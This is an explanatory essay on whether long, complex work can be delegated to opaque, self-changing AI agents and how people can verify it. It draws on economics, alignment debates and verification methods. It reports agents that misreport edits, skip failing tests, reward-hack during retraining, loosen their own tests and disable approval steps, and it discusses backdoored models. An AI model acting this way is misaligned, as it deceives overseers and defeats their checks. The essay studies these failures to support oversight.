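# Whether complex work can be entrusted to opaque AI systems that change themselves, and how people could check it

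## What it means to delegate to a system that is opaque and changes

To delegate is to give another party a task and some authority to decide how to do it, as managers do with staff and companies do with contractors. In the past two years, many people and companies have also begun to delegate to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can plan a job, run commands, edit files and work unattended for hours or days. These agents differ from earlier software because nobody can reliably tell from their internal workings why they act as they do, and because they change over time, sometimes through their own activity.

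When people delegate work, the authority they hand over matters as much as the task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request such as "fix this piece of code" leaves most of the job open. The agent interprets the request, plans the work and chooses the actions. It also decides how to report what it did, so the delegator learns about the job largely from the agent.

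### An example: two months on payment software

Suppose a subscription company gives an AI agent two months to rewrite its payment software, which charges cards, issues refunds and sends figures to the accounts department. The old program has run for fifteen years, and most of the people who wrote it have left.

The head of engineering specifies the job in a few pages. The new program must charge customers exactly what the old one would, handle three more currencies and go live without interruption. She sets a budget and gives the agent the code and a copy of the database. Over the two months she sees weekly summaries, a page of passed tests and a demonstration in which a card payment goes through. At the end she has 200,000 lines of finished code, and her team finds time to read perhaps a twentieth of them.

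The agent makes several thousand small decisions in between that she never sees. It decides whether the program charges a card again when the bank takes too long to respond, and whether to round the tax on each line of an invoice or on the total. It may have removed an odd rule for customers in one country because it looked like dead code, or loosened a test that kept failing. Her specification covers none of this, because she did not know she needed to specify it.

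The company is invented, but users report similar mishaps. In one case that Mittal and colleagues gathered, an agent reported updating 15 files but had left one of them untouched. In another, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. The researchers searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 failures in how agents handled delegated work. In about a tenth of these, the agent had misreported its own actions. People post when something has gone wrong, so these counts don't measure how often agents fail. The team also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures they rated most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

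### Why access to a network's weights is not understanding

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Text enters as numbers, which each layer multiplies by other numbers, called weights, before passing the sums on. The last layer gives a probability for each possible next word. The weights start out random, and training repeatedly adjusts them slightly in whichever direction brings the output closer to the target. No one writes down a method for a task such as issuing refunds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into how trained networks work internally, reports that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Nearly two years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still describes an "interpretability gap"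 between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

A company can have every weight of its model and still be unable to explain why the model did something. Examining single neurons explains little, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The model may also use a method that no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to do modular addition (the kind people do on a clock face) using Fourier transforms. Researchers worked out its method only afterwards.

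Other AI systems can now read weights to some extent. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) followed up a report from MIT that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what a small network was for from its raw weights. The team replicated the finding with four game-playing networks, each shown to Astra three times, and Astra named the right game every time. On three games the team had invented, it recovered where things sit on the board but mostly missed how the game works. The team also tested it on small language models that had been poisoned, meaning trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. Astra picked out a model poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs and one poisoned afterwards in 7 of 10, but it never found the trigger or described the misbehaviour.

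Other tests had similar results. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all of the roughly 125,000 weights of a network that sorts satellite photographs with 99.57% accuracy, and the model mistook it for a classifier of animal pictures. Larger networks are harder to read. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites a finding that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did less well at 3,457. The models companies use have billions. Better tools help. In the MIT experiments summarised in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Astra failed in all four attempts to spot a flattering language model from its weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs once it could see which earlier words the models drew on at each step.

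Weights can be legible, so the opacity comes from how training arranges them. When Astra composed the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout itself, instead of training the network, two models translated them back into a short program. The program made the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions that Goworek and colleagues tried.

An opaque system is one whose behaviour people can observe but whose reasons they cannot reliably work out by examining its internals. Opacity comes in degrees, and it describes the agent rather than the work it delivers. The payment software is ordinary code that any engineer can read, given enough time. But the head of engineering cannot see why the agent wrote it that way, or whether it took the same care in the parts she was unlikely to open.

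### Four kinds of change

The agent that finishes the payment software in week eight may differ from the one that began it. The change could come from an update by the maker, learning from use, the agent's edits to its own code and tools, or a model's work on its successor. Who decides on the change and who can notice it depend on which of these caused it.

The most familiar change is an update by the maker. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) observes that a new release of an ordinary software library has a version number, and customers test it and choose when to adopt it. When customers rent a model over the internet, the maker decides when to change it and can do so without changing its address, so customers may have only the model's behaviour to go by. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All nine offer dated version names, but only two publish a list of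 which dated version a general product name currently points to, and none publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model customers get is the one that went through the safety tests. The maker can also miss the effects of a change. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent, that made the product worse without altering the model's weights. Users complained, but the company's own tests at first failed to reproduce the problem (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

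A system can also learn from use, either through retraining or through notes that it keeps in its own memory. The software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it and deciding whether to release it. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two habits that the model picked up this way. Because the company discarded training examples that contained a malformed command, Composer learned to issue such commands in tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Both are examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to achieve. Cursor caught the drop in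 editing by monitoring its figures, but a single user would probably have noticed only that the tool asked a lot of questions.

Some agents learn by writing notes that they read in later sessions, while their weights stay the same. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts such notes as self-change only when they shape later behaviour. Anthropic sells a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and rewrites its memory. Customers can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that a log shows which session each note came from and that customers can restore an earlier version. Because the notes are plain text, this is about the easiest kind of change to notice for anyone who reads the log.

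An agent may also edit its own code and tools. Every language model runs inside a harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools, permissions and tests, and coding agents now write parts of theirs. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) argues against calling all such edits "self-improvement", because a new tool changes what the agent can do, while an edited test changes how people judge its work. The paper gives the example of an agent that rewrites a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool permission to write, and then switches off the approval step that governed the tool. The agent chooses these edits itself, within whatever the operator lets it change, and an operator who keeps old versions can compare them. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own code and prompts under review by several models, with a shutdown command that the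 agent's code may not delay. However, the review of the whole code base runs only in the agent's most thorough mode.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put learning from use and self-editing into one formula. Let Π stand for the whole system: the model, its prompts and memory, its tools, and the way the parts fit together. After job number *j* there is a record of what the system did, τ, and some feedback on how it went, *r*. A rule *f* turns these into the next version:

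Π<sub>j+1</sub> = *f*(Π<sub>j</sub>, τ<sub>j</sub>, *r*<sub>j</sub>)

If a delegator tests Π<sub>0</sub> and later hands over job 40, Π<sub>40</sub> does that job. The feedback can come from a person or be the system's own estimate of how well it did.

Finally, a model can help to build its successor by writing training code and running experiments. This already happens on a large scale. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes Anthropic's statement in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. The maker's staff still choose which model to release, but they base that choice partly on work the old model did. Customers see a new version name, just as with any update. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. The question matters in practice to a delegator because the successor has new weights, so a good record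 of the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one.

### Three remedies

Checking the work means testing whether the delivered result is right. The head of engineering could run last year's payments through the old program and the new one and compare the results to the cent. She doesn't need to understand the agent to do this, and it doesn't matter whether the agent changed along the way. But a test covers only the cases someone thought to include, and last year's payments contain nothing in the three new currencies. One of the three changes to Claude Code contained a bug that appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it got past human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests.

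Checking the worker means gathering evidence about the delegate's competence and honesty, so that people can rely on work they have not checked. She might give the agent smaller rewrites whose correct results she already knows, or plant a fault and see whether the agent reports it. This evidence helps her judge the 190,000 lines that nobody read, but it is about the version she tested and becomes less reliable as the agent changes.

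The remaining remedy is to limit what the agent can do. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several ways to narrow an agent's authority: it can expire on a set date, apply only under stated conditions, pass down only a fixed number of levels to other agents, or require several people's consent. For agents that modify themselves, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying credentials to a fingerprint of the current model, instructions, tools and memory, so that any change to these cancels the credentials until someone renews the permission. In the payment case, the agent could work on a copy of the database without access to live cards, and the switch to the new program could require approval from two engineers. These restrictions limit the damage the agent can do during the job, but they don't stop a wrong rounding rule from taking effect once the software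 goes live.

### Why the size of the job matters

A delegator can throw away an hour of bad work, but two months of work is harder to undo because the later parts depend on the earlier ones. Suppose an agent is replacing a company's old program, and in week one it sets up the database so that each customer has a single currency. By week eight, the refunds, tax rules and monthly reports all assume this. The company discovers the mistake after it has switched off the old program, when a few hundred customers have moved abroad and their refunds come out wrong. Fixing it then means rewriting much of the new program and correcting live records by hand.

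Small error rates add up over many decisions. If 200 decisions each have a 99.5% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 37%. For ten decisions it is 95%. A reviewer who caught nine in ten errors would raise the 37% to about 90%, but she would have to check all 200 decisions. Real errors are seldom independent. For example, an agent that has misread the tax rules will misread them in every decision that depends on them.

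Approving each change separately may not protect the system as a whole. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) tested a set-up in which an agent proposes lasting changes to its own behaviour and a separate program accepts or rejects them. Of the 383 proposals that the program rejected after replaying past cases, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something else. Performance declined as changes accumulated, even though each had passed the program's checks.

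Mittal and colleagues think people may be giving agents larger tasks as models get better at following instructions. Among the failures they collected, the share that involved ignored instructions or abandoned plans fell from 31% to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, while the share that involved agents continuing without progress, wasting resources or stopping too early rose.

There are four broad views of such delegation. Some people say that handing over work nobody can check operates like a scam, even when nobody means to cheat, because the delegate succeeds by producing what looks right. Others think that good enough checking can replace trust. A third group thinks an AI system can earn trust and receive more authority in stages. A fourth thinks companies can manage AI much as they manage human contractors, and Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) offer a detailed scheme for this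 in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI work is easier to check than to do. Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research* raises the concern that, for research nobody yet knows how to do, grading the work may be only slightly easier than producing it. People also disagree about whether AI systems report their work honestly, whether inspection could reveal if they do, what anyone can prove about a system that rewrites itself, and how much of its tested behaviour survives the next change.

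## The view that delegation without checking works like a scam

People who hold this view think a delegator who cannot judge the work will usually end up with work that only looks right, even if everyone involved means well. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) about plans to have AI systems solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Those plans matter more now because, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have in effect admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI systems can improve themselves.

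### The ignorant client

Wentworth starts from *The Expert*, a comedy sketch about a business meeting. A client wants seven red lines, each perpendicular to all the others, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. An engineer explains at length that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that drawing them is possible in principle.

Wentworth thinks something like a scam happens by default when people hand over thinking they could not do themselves. The client does not know what she needs, what to ask or which requests make sense. A good expert may ignore the impossible parts of her request and do something useful. But an expert can also deliver something that looks right and hide its faults, which is probably profitable. Sometimes the two wrongly believe they understand each other, and sometimes an honest expert guesses wrong about what the client wants.

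He considers the sketch too optimistic because its client has at least found a real expert. Someone who knows nothing about a field is just as likely to hire another person who knows nothing about it. With an AI system, the equivalent of hiring is choosing which behaviour to prompt for or reward in training. If people rate a model's answers and the company trains it on those ratings, training will favour expert reasoning only where the raters can recognise it.

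A client cannot get bad work fixed if she cannot tell that anything is wrong with it. In the payment example, the head of engineering would have to know about the odd rule for customers in one country before she could ask whether it had been kept. Wentworth concludes that the client's ignorance is the main bottleneck. Most proposals for getting alignment research out of AI, such as further training or having several copies of a model work together, try to make the AI a better expert but do not reduce the client's ignorance.

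### Why paying more may not help

In another essay, *What Money Cannot Buy*, Wentworth describes two households in the smallpox outbreak of 1774. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, scratched his wife's and children's arms and rubbed in pus from a cow with cowpox, a mild disease that farmers knew protected against smallpox. None of them caught smallpox, but Louis XV of France died of it that May. The king could have offered a fortune for a remedy, but he had no way to tell Jesty from the many people with useless ones, and the leading doctors of the day would probably have advised him against Jesty's method.

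The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how buyers' ignorance can drive good products off a market. Suppose the used cars in a town are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly across that range, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so there is a single price. At $10,000 every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only $7,500 to a buyer. At $7,500 the owners of the best cars keep them, and the average remaining car is worth $5,625 to a buyer. Each price cut removes the best of the remaining cars until nothing sells, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The same could happen with AI work. An agent that tests its work thoroughly uses more computing time than a careless one, and delegators who cannot see the difference have no reason to pay for the extra testing.

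Akerlof's buyers learn a car's quality once they drive it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the harder case of credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Medical treatment and car repairs are standard examples. A driver whose car runs again after a repair cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) describe three ways sellers can exploit this. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem, as when an agent tests each new currency with only one payment. Overtreatment means doing more than the problem needs, such as rewriting a whole module to fix one line while the customer pays by usage. Overcharging means billing for work the seller did not do. The agent that reported updating 15 files but left one of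 them untouched did something similar, whether or not anyone paid extra for it.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also worked out when a market prevents all three by itself. Customers must be alike, both in the problems they are likely to have and in what a solution is worth to them. Diagnosis and repair must be so closely tied that a customer stays with the expert who made the diagnosis. There must also be either liability, meaning the seller has to solve the problem, or verifiability, meaning the customer can see which service she received.

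*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) explains the last condition with the example of a car whose cooler leaks. A gasket might cost the mechanic $50 and a new cooler $400. If customers can see which part he fitted, prices tend to settle where he makes the same profit on either, for example at $150 and $500, so he has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If customers cannot see the part but he is liable for the result, the market tends towards one price for any repair, perhaps $300, and he earns most by fitting the cheapest part that fixes the leak. Without either protection, he earns most by always fitting a gasket and billing for a cooler. Customers who expect this will pay only for a gasket, so people who need a cooler cannot get one.

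Real markets often fall short of these conditions. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review a field experiment in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, 50 of whom recommended treatment. In a study of insurance agents in India, as few as 5% of recommendations suited the customer. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) tested the theory in an experiment with 936 participants. Liability made a large difference, but verifiability made only a small one, although the theory predicted that both would work equally well. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient.

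This result weakens the hope that logs will make AI agents behave well, because a log of every command provides verifiability, the weaker protection in the experiment. Liability works only if someone notices the failure and someone can pay for it. An agent cannot pay, so its maker or operator would have to. A tax office will eventually complain about a wrong tax rule, but a mistaken judgement that an AI system is safe may go unnoticed until the system does harm.

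### The comparison with fraud

Some writers compare AI products to scams. In *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, the software developer Glyph writes that today's AI tools feel more like a grift than like software because they lack features that real work would require. Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, likens chatbots to psychics who give cold readings. These psychics make statements that sound specific but fit almost anyone, and listeners connect them to their own lives. Bjarnason argues that training on human ratings rewards something similar, since raters without the time or knowledge to check facts will judge answers by tone and structure.

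He also recounts the case of a student who took up astrology and had many satisfied clients. One client was delighted with a reading that the student later realised was based on a wrongly cast horoscope. He began to understand only then that his success had nothing to do with astrology, and that he had fooled himself before fooling his clients.

Bjarnason's larger claim, that chatbots' intelligence is an illusion in the user's mind, is hard to defend now that models write most of the new code at Anthropic. But his point about ratings applies to capable systems too. In a later essay, *Trusting your own judgement on AI*, he adds that cleverness offers little protection, because con artists' methods bypass a person's reasoning.

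None of these writers compares delegation to particular kinds of fraud, so the comparison below goes further than they do. In an advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a fee to release a much larger sum, then pays more fees to clear up supposed difficulties, and the sum never arrives. In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profit.

Someone who delegates a long job to an AI agent is in a similar position. In the payment example, the head of engineering commits money and access in week one, but she can't confirm that the work is sound until much later, when real customers in three new currencies have paid, moved house and asked for refunds. Until then she relies on weekly summaries written by the agent she is supposed to be judging, much as investors in a Ponzi scheme rely on statements from its operator. The agent reassures her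 early on by showing her one card payment going through, just as a Ponzi operator reassures investors by promptly honouring small withdrawals.

Stopping also gets harder over time. A victim who has paid three fees may pay a fourth because giving up would make the loss certain. By week six, the head of engineering has spent most of her budget and promised the sales team the new currencies. If she has doubts then, the easiest thing to do is ask the agent whether everything is on track.

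The greatest difference is that delegation can go wrong without anyone intending to deceive. A fraudster knows that the money does not exist. With an AI agent, the maker may believe in the product, the delegator may have written the best specification she could, and the agent may not be trying to mislead anyone. Much of the 200,000 lines may also work well, and an engineer can run the program, read parts of it or have someone else review it before it touches a live card. Fraudsters avoid that kind of inspection. A Ponzi scheme is bound to collapse because it earns nothing, while a delegated project may succeed. The seller of an AI agent also wants the customer to come back next month, although the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues suggests that reputation is a weak safeguard when customers cannot judge what they bought.

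### How approval can rise while quality stands still

Dentists and mechanics who do unnecessary work do it for money, which an AI agent does not earn. But training can have a similar effect. When developers train a model on human approval, whatever reviewers approve becomes more common, including errors they missed.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent produces 100 deliverables, of which 30 are sound. The reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones, which makes 27, and 20% of the 70 unsound ones, which makes 14. Of the 41 that pass, 66% are sound. If selection for approval raises the share of unsound work she accepts from 20% to 60%, she still accepts 27 sound deliverables but also 42 unsound ones. Of the 69 that then pass, only 39% are sound.

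| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound deliverables out of 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Sound work approved | 27 | 27 |
| Unsound work approved | 14 | 42 |
| Total approved | 41 | 69 |
| Share of approved work that is sound | 66% | 39% |

A manager who tracks approvals would see them rise by two thirds and might well give the agent more to do. In general, if a share *s* of the work is sound, and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of sound work and *f* of unsound work, then the share of approved work that is sound is

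*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

With *f* at 60%, the agent would have to produce about 56 sound deliverables instead of 30 to make approved work as reliable as before.

The reviewer's false-approval rate can rise even if she checks as well as she did at the start. Suppose she catches every obvious flaw but misses four in five subtle ones. If a quarter of the unsound deliverables have only subtle flaws, her false-approval rate is 20%. If training removes obvious flaws faster than subtle ones, until three quarters of the unsound deliverables have only subtle flaws, the rate rises to 60%. Experiments with human judges are needed to find out how far this happens in practice.

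*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this mechanism central to its case against relying on AI agents for alignment research. The paper argues that even if the agents are not secretly working against anyone, they could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that the next AI system is safe. Some of the judgements behind such an assessment have no clear standard of correctness, and people get them wrong in systematic ways. Training on human approval teaches agents the same mistakes, and the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

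They give further reasons why the errors could be harder to spot than those in human research. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being tested that the test is for scheming. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to hurry.

Their errors may be linked as well. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent writing ten papers that each provide evidence its successor is safe, but all rest on the same mistaken assumption. If each paper had an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If only their shared assumption could be wrong, the chance would be one in five. A varied group of AI systems might catch more of each other's lapses, as Clymer suggests in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*,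 but copies of one model are likely to share them.

### Dishonest delegates and sincere ones

A delegate can mislead deliberately or out of ignorance. A dishonest delegate hides something it knows, so the delegator can look for signs of concealment. Its account may contradict the logs or change when she asks again, and it may behave differently when it believes nobody is watching. She can also plant a fault and see whether the delegate reports it.

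A sincere but incompetent delegate passes all of these tests, because its reports match its beliefs, it answers follow-up questions consistently, and it does not object to inspection. Wentworth notes in *What Money Cannot Buy* that many false experts believe in their own expertise. He also gives an example in which an honesty test makes matters worse. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has proposed. Researchers examine the model's internals and find that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model is not trying to deceive them and trusts its answer, even though the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan will work. Wentworth expects real mistakes of this kind to be subtler.

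Still, a sincere delegate is easier to work with once the delegator suspects a problem. It will help look for its own errors and mention its doubts, whereas a dishonest one can put its faults where the checks do not reach. Sincere errors are harder to notice than deliberate ones mainly when people treat evidence of honesty as evidence of competence. Current models are not clearly sincere or dishonest, since they sometimes oversell unfinished work without any sign of a larger plan.

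### The reply that people outsource all the time

Many readers objected that Wentworth's argument proves too much. Most office workers do things their managers could not, and companies produce airliners and smartphones that no one person could design, because it is often easier to see that work is right than to do it. A review below the 2023 post adds that if this were mostly false, someone who had solved alignment could not convince others any better than someone who had not, and open debate would hardly work.

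Wentworth answered that most everyday outsourcing is easier. Often the buyer could have done the work herself, only needs something that will impress other non-experts, or is buying a standardised product. Patients are easy to fool, but doctors have some idea of what should work and can tell to some extent when a colleague is wrong. Custom work is harder to outsource. Wentworth's uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write a simple program for keeping track of customers, and the program is a mess. In Wentworth's experience, companies that make good software have managers who used to write software.

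One reader pointed out that the uncle could see the program was slow and full of bugs without knowing how to program. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle could not afford to pay one developer after another until he found a good one. AI changes this part of the argument, because another attempt by an agent may cost very little. However, a client who orders twenty versions and keeps the one that looks best is still choosing by appearance.

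The reply is strongest where anyone can see whether the work succeeded. Nobody needed to understand rockets to see that the Apollo 11 astronauts had come back from the moon. Later history also favours the critics in the case of Louis XV, because once clinical trials came into use, people with no medical training could find out which vaccines worked. The king lacked a method of testing as much as he lacked medical knowledge. On alignment, Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He thinks that much of the research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but that other kinds may be especially hard to judge.

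Wentworth restated his view in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which compares his beliefs with those of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects people to delegate much of the work to AI. Wentworth wrote that if he researched a random object in his house in depth, he would usually find it bad in ways that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Critics replied that this shows only that checking is hard, because a refrigerator with a dozen hidden faults can still be far better than anything its owner could build.

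In the discussion of that post, Wentworth made a narrower claim that this objection does not refute. He argued that for an AI system that could kill everyone, a single property that is necessary for survival but hard to verify is enough to block outsourcing. A refrigerator's owner can accept many hidden faults because they do little harm. The argument is therefore much weaker for ordinary work, where a company can survive a few bad surprises, than for judging whether a powerful AI system is safe. Wentworth still thinks there is a real chance that AI will do most alignment work successfully, though he does not expect such outsourcing to work in most cases.

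### Learning the field first

Another objection is that people who cannot recognise good alignment research cannot do it themselves either, so the argument would rule out doing the research as well as delegating it. Wentworth replied that people's understanding grows as they work on a problem, which makes it possible to delegate later. He advises people to become more expert before handing over the work. Partial knowledge also helps, because clients usually catch more problems as their understanding improves.

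He sees other remedies as limited. Better design can prevent some mistakes, but only if the designer knows which ones to prevent. In a story he retells, pilots kept retracting the landing gear by accident until someone put a small rubber wheel on its lever. A buyer can also ask what a supposed expert stands to lose. Jesty tried his method on his own family, but an AI agent risks nothing comparable.

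There is some evidence that knowledge protects buyers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. In the payment example, the head of engineering could have her own team rebuild the refund system by hand before delegating the rest. The team would find some of the odd rules and learn which questions to ask. They still could not read 190,000 more lines, but they would know better which ones to read.

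The advice is hardest to follow where nobody is an expert yet. Wentworth accepts that people will probably not have a good understanding of smarter-than-human AI before it exists. His argument suggests that someone who cannot learn enough to judge the work should not delegate it if a serious mistake would be intolerable. But having people do the work is not always safe either, since a new employee could also mistake the odd rule in the old payment program for dead code.

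## The view that checking can replace trust

Wentworth's argument applies to clients who cannot tell good work from bad. Other researchers think that people who choose their methods well can usually tell the difference, and can then use a delegate they have no reason to trust. Jan Leike set out this position in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he was at OpenAI. He wanted AI systems to produce most alignment research and people to evaluate it, discarding whatever they could not evaluate rigorously. Geoffrey Irving, now at the UK's AI Security Institute, has worked since 2018 on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Both approaches depend on work being easier to judge than to produce.

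### Why the delegate would stop mattering

If a check catches every fault that matters, an agent's opacity and changes stop mattering, just as a surveyor who measures a finished wall does not need to know who built it. If an update makes the agent's work worse, the check will reject more of it rather than let bad work through.

Checking only works if the delegate cannot alter the check, as an agent does when it rewrites its own tests. The delegator also has to keep checking. Leike wants highly capable systems to always face some chance of supervision, including after release. He warns that people who count on good behaviour carrying over to tasks they never evaluate are "flying blind", because they could not tell if the good behaviour had stopped.

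### Leike's case that judging is easier

Leike's clearest examples come from computer science. It takes a few minutes to confirm that an exam timetable never puts a student in two rooms at once, but finding such a timetable for a large university can be very hard. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find, although nobody has proved it. Leike also points to sport, where fans can see who is winning even if they can't play.

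He thinks the same is true of research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviewers together spend about 12 hours judging it. In an experiment where separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

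Leike also gives exceptions. Food supplements are credence goods, and the market is full of poor ones. Signing your name is easier than telling whether someone else forged it. When he used the signature example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a listener pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one but anyone can verify it. So how easy a task is to check can depend on how people set it up.

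Two of Leike's caveats matter a great deal for AI agents. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden behaviour in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. Code is also harder to judge when it isn't safe to run. In that case, he thinks, rewriting a program from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

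Judging work can also require learning how to judge it first. Reviewing a new cipher takes less work than designing one, partly because cryptographers spent decades learning which attacks to look for. In a young field, people have to do that learning before they can judge anything. Leike himself wrote in a post on X that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate.

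### A check that is cheaper than the work

For some tasks, mathematicians can show exactly how much computation a check takes and how often it fails. One of the simplest checks, published by the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977, tests whether someone has multiplied two matrices (grids of numbers) correctly. Computers multiply matrices constantly, including whenever a neural network runs.

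Suppose a delegate receives two *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and returns a matrix *C* that it says is their product. The delegator picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones. She multiplies *B* by *r*, then multiplies *A* by the result to get *A*(*Br*), and compares this with *Cr*. If *C* is the true product, the two always match.

For a small example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the delegate returns 13 in place of 12. There are four possible choices of *r*:

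| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Error caught |

A wrong product has at most an even chance of passing a trial, whatever its size and however cleverly the delegate chose the error. Let *D* be the difference between the true product and *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one nonzero entry *d*, say in column *j*. Multiplying that row of *D* by *r* gives *d* times the *j*th entry of *r*, plus terms that do not involve that entry of *r*. Changing the entry of *r* from 0 to 1 changes the total by *d*, so at most one of the two values can make the total zero and hide the error. After twenty independent trials, the chance of missing the error every time is at most 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, less than one in a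 million.

Each trial takes *n*<sup>2</sup> multiplications, because multiplying by zeros and ones requires only addition. The textbook method of multiplying two matrices takes *n*<sup>3</sup>. For matrices with 10,000 rows, twenty trials take 2 billion multiplications and the textbook method takes a trillion.

Until recently, nobody could rule out a method of multiplying matrices that takes little more than *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, which would have left the check with almost no advantage on very large matrices. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. As Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, any method needs at least *n*<sup>9/4</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. So checking a product does take less work than computing it, but the guaranteed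 gap is narrow. At 10,000 rows, the minimum is 500 million multiplications or divisions, which is five times the work of one trial but a quarter of the work of twenty. It exceeds the work of twenty trials only above about 2.6 million rows. In practice the check saves far more, because the methods computers use take many more steps than the minimum.

People can accept the exponent without trusting OpenAI's model, because OpenAI had the result formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. People have also re-proved that the faster multiplication method works, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm.

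Freivalds' check fails if the delegate knows *r* in advance, so the delegator must choose *r* after the work arrives. In the small example, a delegate that expected (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column. A fixed set of software tests has the same weakness if an agent can read them while it works.

### Questioning an untrusted computer

Freivalds' check works for one kind of calculation. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, extend the idea to many others. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a powerful but untrusted prover that tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions that depend on random choices. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, but the verifier will very probably reject a false one, whatever the prover does.

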